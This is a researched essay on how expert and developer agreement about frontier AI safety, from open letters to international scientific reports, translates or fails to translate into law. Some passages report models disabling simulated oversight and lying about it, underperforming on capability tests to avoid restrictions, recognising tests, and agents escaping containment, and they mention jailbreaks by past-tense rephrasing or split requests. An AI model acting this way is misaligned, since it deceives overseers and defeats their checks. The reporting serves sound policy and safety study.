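# Agreement among AI developers and experts on frontier AI safety, and its use as a basis for law

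## What can be agreed, and what a law has to specify

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 these companies, and the researchers who study their models, have signed warnings, written joint reports, answered surveys, published safety pledges and proposed rules. In that time the European Union and several US states have passed the first laws on frontier AI, and much of what those laws require resembles what the larger developers already said they did. How far a law can rely on agreement among developers and researchers depends on exactly what they agreed to.

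*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early definition of frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Including models that only could be dangerous matters because many of the precautions the paper proposes come before anyone knows what a model can do. A program built only to search for toxic molecules falls outside the definition, however dangerous it is. The paper acknowledges that its wording is too loose for a regulator to use.

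Three kinds of harm dominate the debate. A model could give an untrained person enough help to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could also find and exploit software flaws well enough to cause a catastrophe, or act outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop ("loss of control"). In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought no model in use was yet that dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits that episode with reviving the White House's interest in safety. The 2023 list of dangers also included mass personalised disinformation. European rules still cover large-scale manipulation but the US state bills do not, so there is only partial agreement even on the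 list of risks.

### Four things people can agree on

The statement that "experts agree about AI safety" may mean they agree that a risk is serious, that certain research is needed, that developers should follow some practice, or that the law should require that practice. Experts can agree on any one of these without agreeing on the next.

Agreement about the risk of AI-driven cyberattacks does not settle which research to fund. Anderljung and colleagues noted that models that discover software flaws might eventually help defenders more than attackers, provided the defenders find and patch the flaws first. Two people who consider AI-driven hacking equally grave can disagree about whether this will happen. One will want money for automated patching, and the other for better ways to measure and restrict what the models can do.

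Experts can agree that model testing needs more research without agreeing on what developers should do with the results. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) called the testing of frontier models "more art than science", which is a good reason to fund research on it. The paper also reported that experts disagree widely about which safety measures would be adequate for which dangerous capability. They may all want a better test of whether a model can help build a bioweapon. If it can, they may still not know whether the developer should filter its answers, vet customers or withhold the model.

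In 2026, agreement between the US government and AI companies on a safety practice did not lead to a legal requirement. In May, several large companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes. In June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for such access before release. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, the order's text rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

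A developer's view of compulsion can also depend on the bill. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the startup advocacy group Engine, reports that OpenAI opposed earlier state efforts and then endorsed an Illinois bill in 2026. Accepting a later one of the four also doesn't always require accepting the earlier ones. A legislator who doubts that the risk is serious can reasonably vote for a duty to disclose in order to find out whether it is.

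### How people put agreement together

Six forms recur. They differ in who chose the words and in how much of the text each participant answers for.

- A signed statement is a text that a few people write and others sign or decline. Signatories endorse all of it, but there is usually very little of it.
- A negotiated report can run to hundreds of pages, and contributors rarely vouch for every one. Joint papers have the same trouble: Anderljung and colleagues were 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and a note on the first page warned that authorship implied neither assent to every claim nor an employer's endorsement.
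- A survey records each person's answer to each question, so it can show where opinion splits. It speaks for the people who answered and for the wording they saw.
- A company pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise that no authority can enforce as such.
- In a drafting process a public body, or experts it appoints, circulates successive drafts and takes comments. Participants shape the text without necessarily accepting the result.
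- A pact with a government covers the companies that join it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has agreements to examine models from five developers before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observed of the earlier ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, that they provided for no public transparency about the tests and left other frontier companies out.

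### What a statute has to fix

Even people who agree that something should be law have not specified most of what the law would require. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) described a "growing consensus" among specialists that developers should report safety information to trusted people in government and industry. A 2023 executive order from President Biden, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, had already required "information, reports, or records" about the training of large models. But as Kolt and colleagues pointed out, the order did not specify what those reports had to contain or what form they should take.

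A statute that a court can apply has to settle seven matters.

1. Who is covered: which models, which companies, in what territory and from what moment. Most frontier laws start with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a rule applies.
2. The duty. In the recent laws this is often a duty to publish and follow a safety framework, the developer's written policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them.
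3. The standard by which someone will judge whether the company complied.
4. Who checks. It may be the company itself, a public official, or an outside body. Third-party evaluation means that an outside body tests the model or audits the developer's safety practices.
5. The penalty.
6. The regulator, meaning the office that receives reports, fills in details and brings cases.
7. The relation to other laws. The contested question in the United States is pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

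The standard is the hardest of these to write. Schuett and colleagues illustrate the problem with driving laws. A speed limit is a rule, so drivers know in advance what it forbids and a camera can enforce it. An instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle, which drivers have to interpret and officials have to apply case by case. Whoever writes a rule must already know which behaviour is safe, and a company can follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. Principles hold up better as technology changes, but they cost more to enforce and give companies less certainty. Legislators can also combine the two by putting a principle in the statute and leaving the detail to a regulator's rules or a standards body's documents. For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues would start mostly with principles, under close supervision, and make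 the requirements more specific as knowledge improves.

Another option is the safety case, a structured argument from the developer that its system is safe enough, which the regulator accepts or rejects. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that regulators use safety cases to identify good practice, then turn it into precise rules for later systems of similar capability. It does not settle whether a company trying to evade regulation would find it easier to exploit a gap in a rule or to persuade an assessor.

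### One sentence turned into a clause

In one survey that Schuett and colleagues cite, 98 per cent of 51 experts agreed with a statement very close to "developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release". Someone drafting a law from that sentence would still have to make a choice about almost every word in it.

**"Developers."** US texts commonly set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation, and the European Union set its threshold at a tenth of that, 10²⁵. Anderljung and colleagues set out the case for such a threshold: it is simple and objective, a company can tell before training starts whether it will cross it, and anyone who can afford that much computation can afford to comply. But better algorithms get more capability from the same computation every year, so increasingly dangerous models can fall below a fixed threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested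 a threshold that falls by formula, much as some sums in US law rise with inflation. They also worried that someone could take a freely released model from just under the threshold and train it further. Computation is also only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

A law can also use revenue to decide which developers it covers. California's 2025 statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A draft federal bill of 2026 would also exempt every developer below $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The June 2026 executive order instead uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model". This test is more closely tied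 to the actual danger than revenue is, but a developer cannot know before training whether its model will be covered.

The results of a **"test"** depend on how hard the tester tries to draw out a model's latent abilities with careful prompts, extra tools or further training, which specialists call elicitation. A test done with little effort makes a strong model look weak, so a law that only requires testing permits a token exercise. Schuett and colleagues set out a range of wordings. The loosest requires "adequate methods". A middle version names the kinds of capability to look for, brings in independent testers and makes the results count in the decision to release. The tightest prescribes the whole testing regime. They favoured loose wording for the time being, because good practice did not yet exist and each company knows best how to draw out its own models' abilities. Under that wording,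 "adequate" will mean what the company thinks it means until an official or a judge disagrees.

The legislature can list the "dangerous capabilities" itself, or a regulator can keep a list and revise it. Anderljung and colleagues raise the risk that such a list could expand over time and overburden developers. California lets large developers define their own capability thresholds within a statutory definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The draft federal bill omits the words "single incident", so harm that accumulates over many small events might also count.

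**"Before release."** A model used only inside the company that trained it has not been released, but it can still escape control or be stolen. In AGORA's text of the California law, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Separate provisions cover risks from internal use. Developers also revise their models constantly, and both California and the federal draft attach new duties to a "substantial" modification. The draft would let the Secretary of Commerce decide what counts as substantial.

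The sentence does not address the remaining matters, and laws and bills differ on those too. Illinois is the only US jurisdiction that requires an independent audit of developers' safety practices, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. An earlier version of California's bill also required audits, but a California Assembly committee postponed the requirement to 2030 so that enough auditors would exist, and the final text dropped it. The bill's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The federal draft keeps the $1 million maximum but counts each day as a separate violation.

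Pre-emption in the federal draft would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models specifically, but states could still regulate what happens after deployment. A required test before release is close to the line between the two, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects that line to be hard to draw for laws that require changes to how a company trains or tests a model.

With one answer chosen for each question, a federal clause might read as follows. The italics mark the choices.

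> *A company with yearly revenue above $500 million* shall test *every model it trains with more than 10²⁶ operations* for *the ability to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, to carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or to evade its developer's control*. It shall do so *before it first offers the model, or a substantially modified version, to anyone outside the company*, using *methods adequate to reveal what a skilled user could make the model do*. *An independent auditor* shall report *each year* to *the Secretary of Commerce* on whether the company has complied. *The Attorney General* may seek a civil penalty of *up to $1 million for each violation*. This section *does not displace stricter state laws*.

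Someone who fully accepts the original sentence could still vote against any of those phrases. The clause also requires less than many supporters of testing probably have in mind. A company could test its model, learn that it gives real help with nerve agents, show its auditor the result and still release the model without breaking this law. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the results to determine whether and how a developer releases a model. To require that, the law would need a second duty with its own threshold and its own decision-maker.

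## Short statements signed by many people, 2023 to 2025

The best-known public statements on AI since 2023 differ mainly in how much detail their organisers left out, and this is much of the reason they drew different signatories. Each detail in a statement gives someone another reason not to sign, just as each detail in a law gives someone another reason to vote against it, but a statement's organisers can simply leave the detail out.

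### A letter with demands and a sentence without

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of powerful technologies, published the first of these statements, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and governments were to impose it if the companies did not agree to one quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

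Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at launch, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total has since reached 31,810. Few people at the leading developers signed, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

Most signatories had no part in the wording. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. Some then qualified their support in public, which the institute said was fine because it did not think full consensus on all the difficult issues was possible. The institute also had to explain what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It suggested using training computation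 as a proxy, though someone would still have to choose the threshold.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the statement was so short because Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks and about what to do. Hendrycks said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

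The organiser of a short statement can attract a wide range of signatories by leaving out points on which they disagree. Suppose one researcher fears engineered viruses and another fears a system that escapes its operators. Naming only one cause may lose one of them, so the organiser names neither. If one expects the danger in five years and the other in fifty, the organiser also leaves out the date. A company head who wants to keep building and a critic who wants the building to stop can both sign, as long as the text does not say how to reduce the risk. The organiser has to make these cuts early, because once people have signed, any change of wording means going back to every signatory.

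The Center's 22-word statement drew signatures that the pause letter lacked. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did more than 350 other executives, researchers and engineers by Roose's count. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists executives from Microsoft, professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did not sign, including Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Nothing in the statement is out of date, whereas the pause letter's threshold, GPT-4, stopped being a sensible one long ago.

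But a legislator could not enact any of the statement, because "global priority" does not specify who should do what. Someone who thinks nuclear war is a hundred times more likely than an AI catastrophe could sign, and so could someone who believes the best protection is for a careful company to build the most powerful systems first. The signatories agreed that the risk is serious, but not on any research, developer practice or law to address it.

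A specific demand can be used against people who never made it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, declined to sign the pause letter but was glad at first that it existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he calls that a mistake. He writes that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as though they had all wanted a pause in 2023.

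### Longer texts from smaller groups

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring a small group of Chinese, Western and other scientists together for several days to write a text jointly, so brevity matters less than it does when signatories never meet. Bengio and Russell founded the series with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The first statement, in October 2023, was still general. It called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a release from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the signatories recommended "red lines", limits that no AI system should cross under any circumstances. Silicon UK reported that they compared the cooperation they wanted with the Cold War contacts that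 helped to prevent nuclear war.

Later in 2024 they met in Venice and proposed a way to enforce such limits. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. An international body would coordinate the national schemes and could eventually set standards for them, and countries could make market access depend on compliance. The proposal is close to a safety case and, unlike the 22-word sentence, specifies what developers must show and to whom.

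According to IDAIS, a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai dealt with misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The group's 2026 statement forecasts that within a year, people with minimal technical skill and no state behind them will have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, according to the summary in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Anyone can check this forecast by the middle of 2027. These texts represent far fewer people than the open letters do. Scientists and governance specialists wrote them, and the company heads who would have to comply are largely missing.

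The Global Call for AI Red Lines took the idea to a much larger group in September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly. Three research and policy groups organised it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Berkeley centre. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026, a deadline that is now weeks away. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) counted more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The campaign now claims more than 300 on its site, Global Call for AI Red Lines, including 11 former heads of state and ministers.

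Unlike the Center for AI Safety's statement, the call names many possible causes of harm, including engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and threats to national security. Almost anyone worried about AI can therefore find their own concern in it. It leaves governments to decide where each line should run, which is the hard part. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) quotes one hint about where to start, that the new limits should build on "existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments".

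### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence* does make a demand. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in".

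Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October. Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed too, as did Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and several evangelical leaders. The Center for AI Safety called it the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute's count now stands at 134,015. Its launch announcement, Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names no head of a frontier developer. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had put their names to a priority, and a prohibition was another matter. (Employees of the companies issued a statement of their own in July 2026.)

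Signatories read the text differently. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Mowshowitz, who also signed, takes it to mean that under present conditions nobody may do anything with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence, while ordinary AI development continues. Russell's version resembles a licensing rule, which would let developers build superintelligence after showing that it is safe and would require an authority able to approve it.

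### Who would certify the consensus

The statement does not specify whose opinion counts. If a legislature copied its wording into a law, a court would have to decide that, as well as how many of those people must agree and on exactly what question.

A legislature could appoint a panel of scientists to decide whether a scientific consensus exists. Whoever chose the members would have considerable control over the answer, and many of the people who know frontier systems best work for companies that would profit from a favorable finding. Polling researchers avoids the need to appoint a panel but creates a dispute over whom to poll, since specialists in AI safety and specialists in computer vision, for example, may well answer differently. A regulator could also hear from experts and make the finding itself, much as drug regulators do. This is probably the most workable of the three options,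 but the legal test would then be the regulator's judgment, and scientific consensus would only be evidence for it.

The word "broad" is also awkward, because the same standard has to apply to agreement about danger and agreement about safety. If the 2023 signatories amounted to a broad consensus on danger without LeCun, a later group could presumably certify safety over Bengio's objection, an outcome few of the 2025 signatories would accept.

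The scientists would also have to agree about a system that nobody had yet built. David Krueger, a machine learning professor in Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. He does not expect investment to change that in the foreseeable future. If he is right, the condition amounts to an indefinite ban, whether or not the signatories intended one.

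Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to this part of the text in an exchange that Mowshowitz recorded. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to a ban "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. The law might forbid the same experiments that could persuade scientists. Ball also feared that enforcement would require a global body with unchecked power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

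Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Tegmark's comparison seems a fair defence of demanding a prohibition before working out the details. It is a weaker defence of the exit condition, because legislators who banned child labour could pick an age and change it later, but there is no comparable number for scientific consensus.

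Public buy-in is easier to write into law as a requirement, since a vote in the legislature or a referendum would satisfy it. An opinion poll would be a poor substitute. In the institute's own poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development. Tegmark restated the second figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who did not choose the status quo, presumably including the undecided, as opposed to a race.

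### What legislators and treaty drafters did with the statements

Several people have since drafted binding texts that would impose a halt. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants superintelligence stopped. It cites the 2025 statement and describes how the statement's prohibition could work as a treaty. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold common in US state laws, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The halt might last decades. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement,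 so governments would decide whether to relax it.

Senator Bernie Sanders quoted both of the institute's texts in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced that March. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, which neither text had asked for. The moratorium would last until Congress passes laws that, among other things, require federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers and protect consumers from higher electricity bills. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Congress would therefore decide when to lift it, and the bill leaves out the condition of scientific consensus that it quotes a few paragraphs earlier. The bill does not quote the 22-word sentence, although that is the one statement the heads of three leading developers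 signed. Sanders used their individual remarks instead, perhaps because those were more vivid or came closer to endorsing a slowdown.

His second bill, from September 2026, is closer to the superintelligence statement but also has no consensus condition. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban on superintelligence would have no stated end. A separate pause on advanced AI development would last until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Experts would sit on an advisory board. The bill's definition is also much broader than the signatories'. It includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which arguably describes models already on sale.

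The campaign group ControlAI wrote a British bill to ban superintelligent AI, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Such bills rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back the bill, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach.

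Krueger told the Canadian committee at a hearing that he had initiated the extinction statement and that Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers had signed it. He then asked for immediate international action to slow or pause AI development. The signatures are good evidence for his claim that prominent researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, but they don't show support for a pause, because the Center left remedies out of the text so that people who disagreed about them could sign.

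### Objections to the statements

Sceptics told Roose in 2023 that AI was too immature to threaten anyone's existence, and that biased and false answers were the more pressing problem. A related complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from such harms. The Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns are "not mutually exclusive" and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act, among other measures. Hendrycks agreed that present harms need attention, but said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 either. These replies describe the organisers' views accurately, but the statements themselves cover less. The pause letter did raise propaganda and lost jobs, but the 22-word sentence doesn't mention present harms, so a legislator would need another source for those.

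Another suspicion is that a company calling its product a possible danger to humanity is also advertising the product's power. The institute responded to the charge of hype by saying that AI systems really were becoming competitive with people at many tasks, and that it might be wrong about how far this would go. The charge is stronger against the extinction sentence, which company heads could sign without harming their business. But Altman also told the Senate that month that he favoured regulation, and he had supported licences for makers of the largest models. A company seeking only publicity would have little reason to ask for this, although licences can also keep competitors out. If the warnings were advertising, they were risky, because Sanders uses remarks by Amodei, Hassabis and Altman in his findings to justify a freeze on the data centres their companies need.

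The most important objection for legislation is that people treat the number of signatures as a measure of expert opinion. This is partly a problem because signatures can be unreliable. Pranksters added false names to the pause letter after it leaked early, and the Future of Life Institute tightened its checks. The institute says it now confirms email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names, but it confirms only some signatures by direct contact or a public declaration. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or in person.

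Even if every signature were verified, we would not know what share of the people asked had agreed, because nobody publishes how many saw the text and declined to sign. The organisers of the 2023 sentence and the 2025 statement had the more modest aim of creating "common knowledge", so that people who privately worry about AI can see that many others do too, and a list of names serves that aim well. Scher and colleagues go further and cite the 2023 signatures as evidence of a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. In the same passage they cite a survey in which 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. That result is worrying, but those respondents were a minority. When California debated its frontier AI bill SB 1047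 in 2024, experts signed rival letters for and against it, and a legislator could not have told from either list which view was more common.

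## Scientific reports written by international panels

The International AI Safety Report gives governments a review of the evidence on the risks of frontier AI. The Singapore Consensus lists the research on those risks that its contributors consider most urgent. Both are series of long reports, with room for the causes, conditions and doubts that the organisers of open letters cut. Both name their writers and reviewers, and neither recommends a particular law.

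### Who decides the wording

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for the first series of reports, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. Each participating government nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The chair makes the final decisions on scope, content and wording.

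A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers used comments "where appropriate", so a company could point out an error or argue for a softer sentence but could not veto the text.

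The British government wrote rules for settling disputes over the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. If panel members object to a passage, the chair and the secretariat look for wording that everyone accepts, and if they can't find any, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version. Members who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix, but company reviewers cannot. The government's web notice on the series, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still described these rules in July 2025, when work on the second report had begun.

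Press releases tend to overstate what governments have agreed to. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) describes the series as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". But according to a disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government, or even of the chair. The United States is not on that edition's list of nominating countries. Bengio has said that US officials commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. A member of Congress can therefore cite the report as the work of experts, but not as something the US government has accepted.

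The second series began at a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) started as a draft compiled from existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the International AI Safety Report. Participants commented in writing and in person over several rounds, and the text was revised to keep "points of broad consensus".

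A second meeting followed on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the new edition came out in July. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese organizations Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. The 14 members of the steering committee include a Singaporean official and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large developers founded.

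Companies were more involved in this text than in Bengio's series, because their staff contributed to it and the first draft drew on their own agendas. The published account of the process describes no procedure for recording dissent. If a participant objected strongly to a point, the writers presumably softened or removed it.

The two series share several contributors. Bengio chairs one and sits on the steering committee of the other. Two of the three lead writers in Singapore, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded the IDAIS meetings with Bengio, also have roles in both. A legislator should therefore not treat agreement between the texts as two panels independently reaching the same conclusion.

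### Findings about the risks

The evidence is strongest on cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues could not tell how much AI had increased the number of attacks, because better detection also raises the number detected. They also could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

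Experts agree about what information AI models can provide on biological weapons, but disagree about how much it matters. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards, and several developers explained that their tests could not rule out that the models would give a novice real help in developing such weapons. Some experts answer that a novice would still need equipment, controlled materials and practical skill.

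The obvious experiment would give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare their progress towards building a weapon. This could break national security laws or the weapons conventions, and publishing the results could be dangerous. Researchers usually measure how much AI helps with harmless procedures instead, so both sides can still disagree about how much it would help with weapons.

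Experts disagree most about loss of control. Some of those cited by Bengio and colleagues think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to three things that nobody can yet observe: how capable future systems will be, whether they will tend to use those capabilities to undermine human control, and how much access people will give them.

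In laboratory tests, researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems could not yet cause a real loss of control. The 2025 edition said its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", according to Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*.

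Some of these findings were soon out of date. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year was too slow, and the team issued two shorter updates in October and November 2025. The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025. By July 2026 the Singapore contributors were writing that new models had raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. They also thought a major AI-assisted biological attack might be possible "within months or years".

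In his September speech to the council (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*), Bengio said that agents built by leading companies had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks by themselves and altered their answers to hide cheating. The report he chaired, published in February, had found no reports of a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. A bill that copied the report's findings would already have needed correcting by September. The speech is no substitute for the report, however, because a legislator who quotes it is relying on one eminent scientist, without the panel and the reviewers.

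### Findings about tests and safeguards

The closest agreement between the two series is that pre-release test results poorly predict how a model will behave after release, which matters for any law that requires testing. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evaluation gap" and give several causes.

Some models can tell when someone is testing them. In several experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous capabilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. The 2026 Singapore edition adds a case from commercial testing. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not treat its results for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 as reliable evidence of whether the model was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

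Other tests fail to detect the harm. In one study, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

Safeguards have improved, but they still fail. People have bypassed some of them by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense, and can also split a request into innocent-looking steps. The Singapore contributors write that people can "consistently" circumvent the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are even harder to protect, and the contributors put them only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where a system often has to meet a numerical standard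 of reliability. Nobody can yet give that kind of assurance for a frontier model, so developers layer several imperfect safeguards and hope that if one fails, another will work.

These gaps are the starting point for the Singapore research agenda, which the 2026 edition divides into four areas:

- Risk assessment is about measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes secure facilities in which outsiders can test models.
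- Development covers methods that come before release, such as filtering weapons-related material out of training data.
- Control means monitoring a system once it is in use and intervening when it goes wrong.
- Societal resilience is about limiting the damage when the other measures fail, for example by patching critical software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The 2025 edition had no separate area for this. The contributors added it because a year of growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough.

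More research would not solve every problem on the list, and the contributors note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. For AI-generated child sexual abuse material, they consider the science fairly mature and blame the continuing problem on slow standardisation and adoption. Legislators may find this more useful than the research agenda, because a law can make companies adopt methods that already work.

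### The limit both series accept

The British government's rules for the International AI Safety Report require it to be "neutral on policy issues" and to make no policy recommendations. Bengio wrote that the 2024 interim version left out recommendations "as requested". The 2026 edition also follows these rules, and states that its advisory panel does not endorse any particular regulatory approach. The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus on technical research priorities, "not a policy document", and excludes research on AI policy from its scope.

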